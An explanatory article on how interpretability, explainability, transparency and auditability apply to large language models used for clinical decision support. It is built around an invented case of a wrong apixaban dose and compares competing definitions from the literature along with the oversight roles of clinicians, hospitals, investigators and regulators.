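# Interpretability, Explainability, Transparency and Auditability of Large Language Models in Clinical Oversight

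## How a language model arrives at a clinical recommendation, and who checks it

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using numerical settings that its developer fitted to a large body of writing. Clinicians now use these models for clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a specific patient. Clinical oversight means that clinicians, hospitals, investigators and regulators check those recommendations and have the power to reject or stop them.

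Four properties of a system affect how well anyone can do this checking. Interpretability is how far a person can follow the model's own process for turning an input into an output. Explainability is how well someone can make a given audience understand reasons for an output. Transparency is how much a system's makers disclose, or let others inspect, about its data, design, tests, version and limits. Auditability is how far an independent party can reconstruct, test and judge what a system did against a stated standard. Writers dispute these definitions and often use the words interchangeably, but a language model can have any one of the properties without the others.

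American clinicians have adopted these tools quickly. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers medical questions from the research literature, grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports these figures in its summary of a study of about 950,000 clinicians, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. Of the clinicians' queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's blog commentary on the study, *When the answer will be there* (2026), notes that three of the authors came from OpenEvidence, and that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. Clinicians have less knowledge to check an answer against when they ask about an unfamiliar field. The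 study did not measure whether the answers were right.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians reported at least one AI application in their practice. The share using AI summaries of research and standards of care rose from 13% in 2024 to 39%, and 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. Since September 2026, clinicians have also been able to ask OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare questions about a patient's chart, according to ASCO AI in Oncology (2026). In December, OpenEvidence offered to connect to any US hospital's record system for free (Hughes, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, 2026).

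### A wrong dose of apixaban

An invented case illustrates the problem of oversight. An 82-year-old patient has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The patient weighs 70 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. The clinician asks a language model for the right dose of apixaban, an anticoagulant sold as Eliquis. The model recommends the reduced dose, 2.5 mg twice daily. It also writes out its reasons, or rationale, in fluent prose: the patient's advanced age and kidney function raise the risk of bleeding, so the lower dose is safer.

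The advice is wrong. The US label for Eliquis (FDA, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, revised April 2025) sets the dose at 5 mg twice daily for most patients with this condition. It lowers the dose to 2.5 mg for patients with at least two of three characteristics: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient has only one. The label also halves the dose for patients who take certain drugs that raise apixaban levels, such as ketoconazole or ritonavir, but this patient takes none. The right dose is therefore 5 mg, and the model's advice would give the patient half the labelled amount of a drug meant to prevent strokes.

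Much of the rationale is nonetheless true. The patient is old, and bleeding is the drug's main danger. Even the remark about the kidneys has some basis. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, a common estimate of how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, gives about 47 mL per minute for a man of this age and weight and about 40 for a woman, well below the figure for a healthy young adult. But the label's dosing rule is based on the creatinine level in the blood, and 1.2 is under the threshold. A busy reader could easily accept the advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, attribute it to over-trust of fluent output and to vigilance that declines with use.

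Real models have made errors of this kind. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems on four short hospital cases. In a case that depended on a small rise in creatinine, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury and gave the same recommendation in all five runs. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 100 invented patients with chronic kidney disease. Rates of clinically incorrect reasoning, such as made-up guideline thresholds, ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 27% for DeepSeek R1, although the count includes some cautious reasoning that a specialist might defend.

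### From the patient's record to the advice

The model receives more than the clinician's question. A system prompt, which contains instructions from the vendor or the hospital, comes before the question, and the clinician usually does not see it. It sets the model's role, the form of the answer and sometimes the clinical rules to apply. The software then adds facts from the chart. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes such an arrangement at a Dutch academic hospital in 2024. The record system sorted each patient's message into one of four categories, each with its own prompt. The prompt combined specific instructions with the message and selected chart facts such as age, allergies and the medication list. GPT-4 then drafted the reply.

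System prompts can strongly affect a model's recommendations. In the kidney study, the prompt spelled out the eligibility thresholds for two classes of drug, and all four models caught 97% to 100% of the cases in which a patient was missing one. Yeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models following the prompt. For a third class, the prompt gave only a general indication. It did not mention the researchers' rule for patients with the most advanced kidney failure, for whom guidelines offer no clear recommendation on starting the drug. In those cases, agreement with the rule ranged from 85% for one model to 10% for two others, though the researchers do not treat disagreement as a clinical error. Someone who saw only the answers could not have told which ones depended on the hidden instructions.

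Many clinical products also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of guidelines, drug labels or journal articles for passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, write that this makes answers easier to verify, because the model can cite what it received, but warn that poor retrieval or poor use of the documents still leads to errors. In the apixaban case, the search might return an article about frail patients and miss the label, or it might find the label and the model might still treat one criterion as enough.

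The software next splits this whole text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks, and turns each into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic, whose results depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. During training, the developer has the model predict the next token in existing text, and a procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, and further training on examples and ratings of good answers, the weights encode a good deal of medical knowledge. Whatever the model has learned of the apixaban rule from the label is spread across the weights rather than held in any single one, along with traces of everything else in its training text about old patients and low doses.

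Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels runs one such model, Qwen3-235B, on its own servers and inside its record system (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*). Most hospitals that use a commercial model send text to a vendor's service and get text back, and never hold the weights.

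At the end of the arithmetic, every token in the model's vocabulary has a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature setting. The software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. Suppose the next token is the dose, the only likely candidates are "2.5" (the reduced dose) and "5" (the full dose), and "2.5" scores one unit higher. At a temperature of 1, the model gives the reduced dose about 73% of the time and the full dose about 27%. At 0.5, the split is about 88% to 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "2.5" approaches 100% even though it is the wrong dose in this case, so a low temperature makes answers more consistent but not more correct.

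Many models write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next token, so it can change the result. If the model writes early on that the patient's kidney function calls for a lower dose, the tokens that follow will tend to fit that statement. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* makes the general point that a single token choice can change how the rest of an answer develops. Some products show the user the chain of thought, some show a summary, and some show nothing. It is unsafe to assume that the chain of thought records how the model reached its answer, because there is evidence that written reasons can mislead.

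Because of sampling, the same question can get different advice. Landon and colleagues asked about each of four cases five times, in fresh sessions. One case asked whether a 72-year-old woman who had just been treated for a bleeding ulcer should restart apixaban before going home. Three systems mostly favoured restarting and three mostly favoured waiting, and two of the six changed their advice in two of the five runs. Only OpenEvidence gave the same recommendation every time in all four cases. Those models date from early 2025, and the cases were judgment calls on which doctors also differ, but later models still varied. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* covered 107 treatment decisions in cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. Repeat answers differed from the first answer 12.8% of the time on average for Gemini 3 Pro,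 22.7% for GPT-5.2 and 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yeh and colleagues still got varying answers with the temperature set to zero, which they attribute to the way providers batch requests and to small rounding differences in the arithmetic.

### A score that a clinician can add up by hand

The label's dosing rule, by contrast, assigns one point each for age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. The dose is 2.5 mg for two or three points and 5 mg otherwise. The patient in the example scores one point, for age, and gets 5 mg. A clinician can do the sum at the bedside, get the same result every time, and see exactly what would change the dose, such as a fall in weight to 60 kg or a rise in creatinine to 1.5 mg/dL.

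Older risk calculators in medicine often work the same way, giving a fixed weight to each of a few facts. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan rate the auditability of such scores as "full" and that of large general-purpose models as "structurally limited", because of their scale and undisclosed training text. They also describe a drawback of the scores' simplicity, which they call feature blindness. The apixaban rule uses three facts and ignores the rest of the chart. A language model can also use a letter about a fall last month or a note that the patient keeps missing doses, which is why clinicians want one. For most questions, then, a points score can't replace the model, and the model's advice has to be checked in some other way.

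### Four questions about the advice

Each of the four properties corresponds to a different question about the recommendation of 2.5 mg:

- Interpretability: can anyone follow how the model got from this patient's record to the reduced dose?
- Explainability: can the clinician be brought to understand the reasons for it?
- Transparency: what have the vendor and the hospital disclosed about the system, including its version, its instructions, its sources and its tests on dosing questions?
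- Auditability: can an independent person reconstruct the event later and test it against the label?

The answers can differ. The clinician in the example received reasons and understood them, but those reasons don't reliably show what happened inside the model. The model may have treated one criterion as sufficient, applied an imperfectly learned tendency to give older patients lower doses, or followed a poorly written line in the system prompt, and it could have given the same rationale in each case. A hospital with a complete record of the exchange could prove the dose was wrong without knowing which of these happened. A vendor could publish every test it ran even if nobody kept a record of this conversation.

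### Who does the checking

The treating clinician checks one recommendation for one patient, often in a minute or two, and can reject it before it does harm. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards that holds US physicians personally accountable for harm from their use of AI, even though the policy accepts that they may be unable to explain how a system reached its output. Ashoo, a physician, divides verification into three checks: that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, that the model has interpreted them properly, and that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. The apixaban error falls under the third, and a clinician can catch it quickly by checking the drug label. When the advice draws on several studies with conflicting results, the clinician may have to redo most of the reasoning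 and lose the time the model saved.

A hospital deals with the whole system. It chooses the product, often controls part of the system prompt and the document collection, and can restrict the tool or switch it off. A wrong dose matters to the hospital mainly as a sign of how common such errors may be, and it cannot rely on staff to report them. At Saint-Luc, 28 physicians tried the assistant for a month before the hospital opened it to everyone, and 1,028 users then held 14,910 conversations over five months. Feedback fell after the pilot, and Griot and colleagues concluded that a hospital also needs automated monitoring.

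Suppose the patient has a stroke four months later and the case is investigated. The incident investigator, who may belong to the hospital's safety team or an outside body, has to establish what the model received, what it produced, what the clinician saw and what the clinician did. Asking the model again will not settle any of this, since its answer may differ by chance or because the vendor has since updated it. The investigator needs an audit log, which records inputs, outputs, model version, settings and user actions. Yeh and colleagues kept a similar record for their experiment, with a digital fingerprint of each prompt and the name of the company that served each response, but they did not keep the logs of individual attempts when a request failed and the software tried again.

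Regulators work furthest from the patient. They decide whether a company may sell a product for a given use, on what evidence and with what information attached, and they can demand changes or a withdrawal when many hospitals report the same fault. A regulator will rarely see the apixaban answer, but it can ask for test results on dosing questions and look for a pattern that no single hospital has enough cases to detect. This work is harder because the product keeps changing. Mesinovic and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration already struggled with medical software that changes after approval, and they expect the frequent new versions of language models to make the problem worse.

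## Four properties or one: the competing definitions

A hospital that asks a vendor for a "transparent" dosing assistant might receive a document about how the model was trained and tested, a paragraph of reasons under every answer, a copy of the weights, or the records of past conversations. Writers on AI have used the word for all of these, so the definition determines what the vendor has to supply and how the hospital could check that it did. Interpretability, explainability and auditability are similarly ambiguous, and the main accounts of them contradict each other.

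### Words that trade places

*Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers on AI in emergency care. Of these, 29 raised transparency, explainability, interpretability or "explicability", without clearly separating the terms. All the terms referred to the same broad concern of whether practitioners and patients can understand well enough how a system reaches its decisions. Lim and colleagues say that in technical papers, by contrast, each term refers to a different property.

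Technical papers are often no stricter with these terms. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies and found that researchers often used them interchangeably. Some called a model transparent because it was simple, such as a shallow decision tree. Others called a deep neural network transparent because they had added a saliency map, an image that highlights the regions with the most influence on the output. A reader can follow each step a shallow tree takes to its answer, but a saliency map doesn't show the steps the network took.

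Authors who do define the terms can define them in opposite ways. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) compares two pairs of definitions. Linardatos and colleagues connect interpretability with the intuition behind a model's outputs, and explainability with its internal logic and mechanics. Gilpin and colleagues use interpretability for the internal processes, and explainability for answers to why a system did or did not do something. A hospital that wanted an "explainable" apixaban assistant would be asking for an account of the network's workings under the first definition, and for an answer to "why 2.5 mg?" under the second.

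Reviewers even disagree about which term Linardatos and colleagues treat as broader. Ebraheem and colleagues report that it is interpretability. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* (Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert, 2022) lists the Linardatos paper among those that treat interpretability as a subcategory of explainable AI.

Some writers try to distinguish the terms with question words, but they disagree about which word belongs to which term. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), links transparency with "what happened" in a system, explainability with "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability with "why" it did so and what the result means to the user. *Is accuracy enough?*, a 2026 paper on decision support in clinical neurophysiology, links explainability with "why"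 and transparency with "how". NIST's definition of interpretability is close to what many others call explainability because it stresses what an output means to the user.

The agencies that assess medical technology have not settled on definitions either. *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies* (Farah, Murris and colleagues, 2023) examined guidelines from eight countries. In the Finnish framework, interpretability means that staff can understand the system's operating logic, and explainability means that they understand where its decisions come from. The French agency asks, under interpretability, which parameters influence a decision and how the company identified them. Under explainability, it asks which factors lead to the decision, so a manufacturer could reasonably give much the same answer to both. None of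 the guidelines offered a method for measuring either property.

### What kind of claim each word makes

In *What Kind of Claims Are Transparency, Explainability, and Interpretability?*, Ringer (2026) asks what kind of claim a person makes by calling a system transparent, explainable or interpretable, and does not try to define the words. A claim of transparency is structural, because it concerns what people can inspect about the system. A claim of explainability is relational, and is true if someone conveys understanding to a specified class of observer. A claim of interpretability is functional, and concerns whether a person with ordinary limits could in principle work out the system's output by following its procedure.

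This suggests what evidence each claim needs. In the apixaban case, an inspector could assess transparency by checking whether the vendor disclosed the model version, the system prompt and the results of its dosing tests. To test explainability, someone would have to show clinicians the rationale and find out what they understood, and a good result with cardiologists would not carry over to patients. To test interpretability, one would give a person the patient's data and the procedure and see whether they reach the same dose.

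Most clinicians would work out the result from the label's three criteria in seconds, but they could not work out a language model's output by hand. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters. Many models of this size use only a small part of their weights for each token, but even 30 billion multiplications, at one per second, would take a person about 950 years and produce a single token.

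Research on how people explain things to each other supports the relational view of explainability. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), people who ask why a model did something need an explanation that is contrastive, selective and socially interactive. A clinician wants to know why the model chose a dose of 2.5 mg rather than 5 mg and which one or two facts made the difference, and may want to ask a further question. An answer that helps one clinician may be useless to another who had a different alternative in mind.

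In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reject this view. They start from older philosophical accounts of scientific explanation, in which something can be an explanation even if nobody finds it helpful. In one of these accounts, a person explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. More laws and facts may make the deduction harder to follow, but it is still a deduction, so complexity alone never makes an event inexplicable. In another, the explanation shows only that the event was probable. In that account, the apixaban advice already has an explanation, because the input, the weights and the rules of arithmetic together entail that "2.5" had, say, a 73% chance of being the next token, but people do not understand it. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that people understand better, though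 the new one sometimes only approximates the original.

Their account is consistent, but it makes explainability useless as a condition of oversight, since every neural network meets it automatically. A hospital that adopted their vocabulary would have to require interpretability to get what Ringer calls explainability. The relational definition is more useful for oversight because a system can fail to meet it.

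Ringer's scheme leaves out auditability, which does not quite fit any of the three kinds. It resembles a relational claim because it depends on a particular outsider, but that outsider has to reach a verdict and can often do so without understanding the model, as with the wrong dose of apixaban. Auditability also depends on things outside the model, such as which records the hospital keeps and what access the investigator has, so the same model could be auditable at one hospital and not at another that deletes its logs. It is best described as a procedural claim that a given independent party, with given records and access, could carry out a check against a stated standard and reach a result.

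The European Commission's expert group on AI has a looser definition. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) describe auditability as making it possible to assess a system's algorithms, data and design processes, and add that this need not mean publishing business models or intellectual property. The group accepts both internal and external auditors. This definition is better suited to auditing a system's design than to auditing a single event in its use.

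### Three candidates for the widest term

Other writers arrange the words in a hierarchy, but they disagree about which belongs at the top.

Kiseleva and colleagues, who work in law and computer science, choose transparency as the overarching concept. They treat it as a legal principle and a "way of thinking" that applies to a system from development to use. They place nine measures under it: interpretability, explainability, communication, auditability, traceability, information provision, record-keeping, data governance and documentation. They also divide transparency into three layers according to who owes it to whom. Developers must first understand their own system, then inform health professionals, who in turn inform patients, and each layer depends on the one before. *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design*, a paper from August 2026, still uses both the hierarchy and the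 three layers. Hohensinner and colleagues also place explainable and interpretable AI within transparency.

Within this hierarchy, Kiseleva and colleagues also define the two most disputed terms. Explainability is the ability to provide an explanation, and interpretability is the ability of the person receiving it to comprehend the system and its outputs. Explanations are therefore tools for achieving interpretability. This nearly reverses Ringer's usage, in which explainability is judged by whether the listener understands, and interpretability requires no explainer.

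Some clinical writers treat explainability as the broadest term. Markus and colleagues, whom Farah and colleagues quote, call a system explainable if its model is interpretable by itself or if someone has added an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (2025) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes the model's inner workings, and a plausible explanation as one that convinces the user. Under Markus and colleagues' definition, the apixaban points score is explainable without an added explanation. The language model's rationale would not meet the definition merely because a clinician found it convincing.

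In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin separates models that people can understand directly from black boxes that someone explains afterwards, usually with a second model that imitates the first. Markus and colleagues instead treat these as two routes to one goal.

Interpretability is the third candidate for the general heading. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses it that way, mainly to show how little the papers claiming interpretability had in common. In some, the word meant transparency, which for Lipton concerns how the model works. In others, it meant post hoc explanation, an account produced after the output that need not reveal how the model arrived at it. Lipton notes that humans are interpretable only in the second sense. Doctors can give reasons for a decision, but the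 process that produces those reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

### How much of a system a person can see into

Lipton's transparency has nothing to do with a company's disclosures. It means that a person understands the mechanism, and it comes at three levels:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the prediction.
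- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp by itself. One branch of a decision tree might cover all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, for example.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the procedure that trained the model well enough to prove things about it, such as that it will always settle on a single solution.

Simulatability is nearly the same idea as Ringer's interpretability. A language model is too large to pass this test. It partly passes the test of decomposability, since anyone can read the words that go in, but nobody can say what a single weight means. It fails the third test because engineers can describe the training procedure exactly but can't prove in advance that the trained model will work on new problems.

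Simple kinds of model are not always transparent. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If it has thousands of inputs, nobody can do the sum in a reasonable time, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network may then be more transparent. The weights can also be misleading. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton concludes that any claim of interpretability should state which definition it uses.

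Later writers kept Lipton's three terms but changed their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Arrieta et al., 2019) nests the levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions do not imply this. For example, a clinician could easily calculate a score from a single input called "index 7" without knowing what that input measured. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead defines algorithmic transparency as a mathematical process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. An open-weight language model is not algorithmically transparent under Lipton's definition, but it arguably is under the 2026 definition, because anyone with enough computing power can inspect every multiplication.

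Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency differently, into three forms, with scientists who depend on complicated software in mind. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel argues that no form guarantees another. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways, so a person may know the algorithm and not understand the code. In climate models, programmers add local fixes over the years that make the model work but have no theoretical basis, so the algorithm on paper may no longer describe what the program does.

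Run transparency is important for language models because their answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, as Yeh and colleagues found. Most of the medical taxonomies have no term for it. An engineer who knew the network's design and every line of its code would still need the details of each run to explain why the model advised 2.5 mg on Monday and 5 mg on Tuesday. An audit log can preserve some of those details.

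Creel sets aside opacity that comes from secrecy or from a lack of technical training, and considers only what skilled creators and users can know. A vendor could therefore refuse every request from a hospital and still have a transparent system in Creel's sense, if its own engineers understood it. For Kiseleva and colleagues, the developers' understanding is only the innermost of three layers. Creel and Ringer also use the same adjectives differently. Creel uses "structural" and "functional" for forms of transparency, whereas Ringer uses "structural" for transparency and "functional" for interpretability.

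### The case for one umbrella and the case for separation

Kiseleva and colleagues have a good practical reason for wanting a single wide principle. Nobody can yet fully explain what happens inside a large neural network. If transparency meant only that, a vendor could say the task is impossible and that it has no further duty. A wide principle removes this excuse. They adopt the European Parliament's distinction between the transparency of algorithms and the transparency of their use. Even when an algorithm cannot be fully explained, people can document the data, record the tests and say who is responsible for what.

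Another argument for treating transparency as the broader term is that explaining and interpreting are things people do, while "transparent" can describe a whole process of development and use. Lawyers already use the word this broadly. European data protection law, for instance, has one principle of transparency and several specific duties that serve it.

When one principle covers nine measures, nobody can tell from the label "transparent" which measure is missing. A vendor can publish a long technical document, call its product transparent and keep no logs. Kiseleva and colleagues object to a similar ambiguity in the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, which used "transparency" for two different duties and, they say, made compliance harder as a result. They propose naming and distinguishing the measures, which is most of what their opponents want. *Seeing without knowing*, by Ananny and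 Crawford, similarly warns against assuming that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it.

The best argument for separating the four properties is that each claim needs its own test, and passing one test is poor evidence of passing another. A combined measure hides these differences. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) compares open and proprietary language models for extracting information from clinical text, and treats "transparency & auditability" as a single criterion. It lists a lack of auditability among the limitations of proprietary models. This criticism has some basis, because a hospital that runs an open model on its own servers can freeze the version and repeat a test years later. But downloading the weights does not create a record of past conversations, and a hospital with a closed model can still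 store the questions and answers that pass through its own record system.

There are two objections to separating the four properties. The first is that clinicians seem to have one concern, which is whether they can understand enough to act. Lim and colleagues suggest that emergency staff may want only information that changes what they do next. Four separate certificates could satisfy a purchasing department without helping the doctor understand the system. This is a fair concern about certification, but it does not show that the four properties are the same. Doctors measure blood pressure and creatinine separately, even though both may bear on the same decision.

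The second objection is that the boundaries are unclear. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers sometimes treat transparency as a property of the system and sometimes as a matter of what people are in a position to know. It is doubtful that a vendor makes a system transparent to a ward doctor by publishing a file that only engineers can read. The objection is partly right, and a claim of transparency should say whether the system is open to the public, the hospital or an auditor. But having access to a document is still different from understanding it, because the vendor controls access, while understanding also depends on the reader.

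Separate definitions are therefore the better basis for contracts, tests and investigations, where someone has to establish whether a vendor has met a particular demand. The umbrella term can still be used for a general legal principle, as long as the specific duties under it keep their own names.

### Systems with one property and not another

A system can have one of the four properties and lack another. The table gives five simplified examples of systems that could give advice on apixaban.

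| System | Interpretability | Explainability | Transparency | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model that gives only a dose | No | No | High for the weights, often low for the training data | Outsiders can test the model, but past answers are lost unless someone logs them |
| Closed model that writes clear reasons | No | Yes, for readers who understand the reasons, which may be untrue | Low | Low without logs and access for testing |
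| Closed model with full logs and test access for an auditor | No | Not necessarily | Low for the public, higher for the auditor | High |
| Points score that a clinician works out and never writes down | Yes | Yes, for clinicians | High | Outsiders can check the rule, but not how the clinician used it |
| Closed model with thorough public documentation and no logs | No | Not necessarily | High for its design, tests and limits | Nobody can reconstruct a past answer |

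The open-weight model is the clearest case of disclosure without understanding. A hospital can have all the parameters that determine the model's advice and still have no idea why it recommends 2.5 mg. The disclosure is also incomplete, because "open" describes only the parameters. Hohensinner and colleagues note that a model's parameters do not link back to its training data, so publishing them does not reveal which texts the model learned from.

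The closed model with clear reasons is the system from the apixaban example. Its explanation succeeded in the relational sense, even though its advice was wrong. Explainability alone guarantees very little. It becomes valuable when the reasons are also true, or at least when they give the clinician something to check.

In the third case, the vendor keeps the weights secret but gives an auditor complete logs and permission to run tests. The auditor could submit several hundred invented patient records that meet one, two or three of the label's criteria. If the model regularly recommended the reduced dose for patients who met only one, the auditor would have found a dangerous fault without looking inside the network. The auditor could then use the logs to identify which real patients had received the same advice.

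The points score is the opposite case. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan credit such scores with "full" auditability, which holds for the rule itself, but following the rule doesn't automatically create a record of how it was applied. Suppose a clinician adds up the points mentally, mistakes a weight of 70 kg for 60 kg, and writes down only the final dose. An investigator can see that the dose is wrong, but can't tell whether the clinician misread the weight, misremembered the rule or never used it.

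The documented system without logs might reassure a hospital before purchase. Its vendor could report the model's accuracy on dosing questions, name the patient groups for which it performs worst, and warn against using it for anticoagulants. None of this would help an investigator find out what the model told a particular clinician or whether the clinician saw the warning.

### What the properties still need from each other

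A model can have some of these properties and lack others, but the properties are not wholly independent. An audit always needs some disclosure, at least to the auditor. In the dosing test above, the auditor has to know which version of the model gave which answers, or the results may describe a product that the vendor has already replaced. Without the system prompt, the auditor could measure how often the model gets the dose wrong and still miss that a badly written instruction was the cause. The vendor can make these disclosures in confidence, so auditability does not require transparency to the public.

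Interpretability also needs disclosure, because nobody can follow a procedure they are not allowed to see. Rudin's definition of a black box includes both functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that are proprietary. If a company sold the apixaban rule as a secret formula, its customers could not work out the dose, although its own staff could do so in seconds.

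An interpretable procedure is usually easier to explain, but it may still need explaining. A patient who has never heard of creatinine will not understand the dose from the points score alone and needs someone to put it into other words. Being able to explain an output guarantees interpretability even less, since a language model can give reasons that readers understand even when no one can follow its workings. Establishing that those reasons are true requires evidence about the model itself, from its internals or from experiments on its behaviour.

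Answering some questions requires several properties at once. Suppose the investigator wants to know whether the model's tendency to under-dose came from training on a particular set of articles. According to Hohensinner and colleagues, researchers can look for such links only if the developer fully discloses both the parameters and the training sources. Even then, they would need a way to connect the two, which current methods do not reliably provide.

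A vendor that withheld its test results or system prompt can still hand them over during an investigation if it kept them. But if nobody recorded a conversation when it took place, the hospital can't recover it later by gaining access to the system.

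## The view that clinicians need models whose workings can be followed

A clinician who uses the points score on apixaban's label can follow every step from the chart to the dose. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models of this kind. Rudin calls a model interpretable when its makers have constrained its form so that people can use it, or so that it fits what they already know about the subject. The makers might limit it to a few facts, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. They might also make it add up separate contributions, or stop the predicted risk from falling when a harmful measurement rises. Rudin offers no single definition because the right constraints differ between fields.

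### Interpretable by design

Rudin objects that when a second model explains a black box, the explanation must be wrong for some patients, because a model that matched the black box for every patient could replace it. An explanation that matches for 90% of patients misdescribes the black box for the other 10%, and a clinician looking at one patient can't tell whether that patient is among them.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly but be wrong about how the model produces them. US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the journalists' model could depend on race even if COMPAS ignored it. Someone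 who fitted a simple model to a dosing assistant's advice might likewise conclude that the assistant halves the dose for patients with walking frames, when it is responding to their age.

It is also hard for users to combine a black box's output with what they know. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. A clinician can see that the apixaban score ignores a recent fall and can decide what to do about it. With a language model, the clinician doesn't know whether the fall has already lowered the recommended dose, and may lower it again for the same reason.

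Rudin argues that the usual defence of black boxes, their greater accuracy, is a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful entries such as age, weight and creatinine. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model that used only age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the simpler models helped the team find errors in the data and improve its predictions.

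An algorithm found the three-rule model by searching for the set of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. For a limited dataset, there are usually many models with nearly the same accuracy, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This does not prove that an accurate simple model exists for a given task, and finding one may take a lot of computation.

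Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box. In the apixaban case, the stricter rule would bar a hospital from using a language model to choose between 2.5 mg and 5 mg, because the label already gives a rule for choosing the dose. Ordinary software could apply the label's rule, perhaps with a language model to find the patient's weight and creatinine in the chart.

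### The charge of a "lethal prejudice"

For some tasks an interpretable model may be less accurate, and insisting on one could then lead to patient deaths. The philosopher Alex London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" and noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, defend interpretability against this charge. They use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, so their defence covers more systems than Rudin's does, although they share Rudin's doubts about explanations added afterwards.

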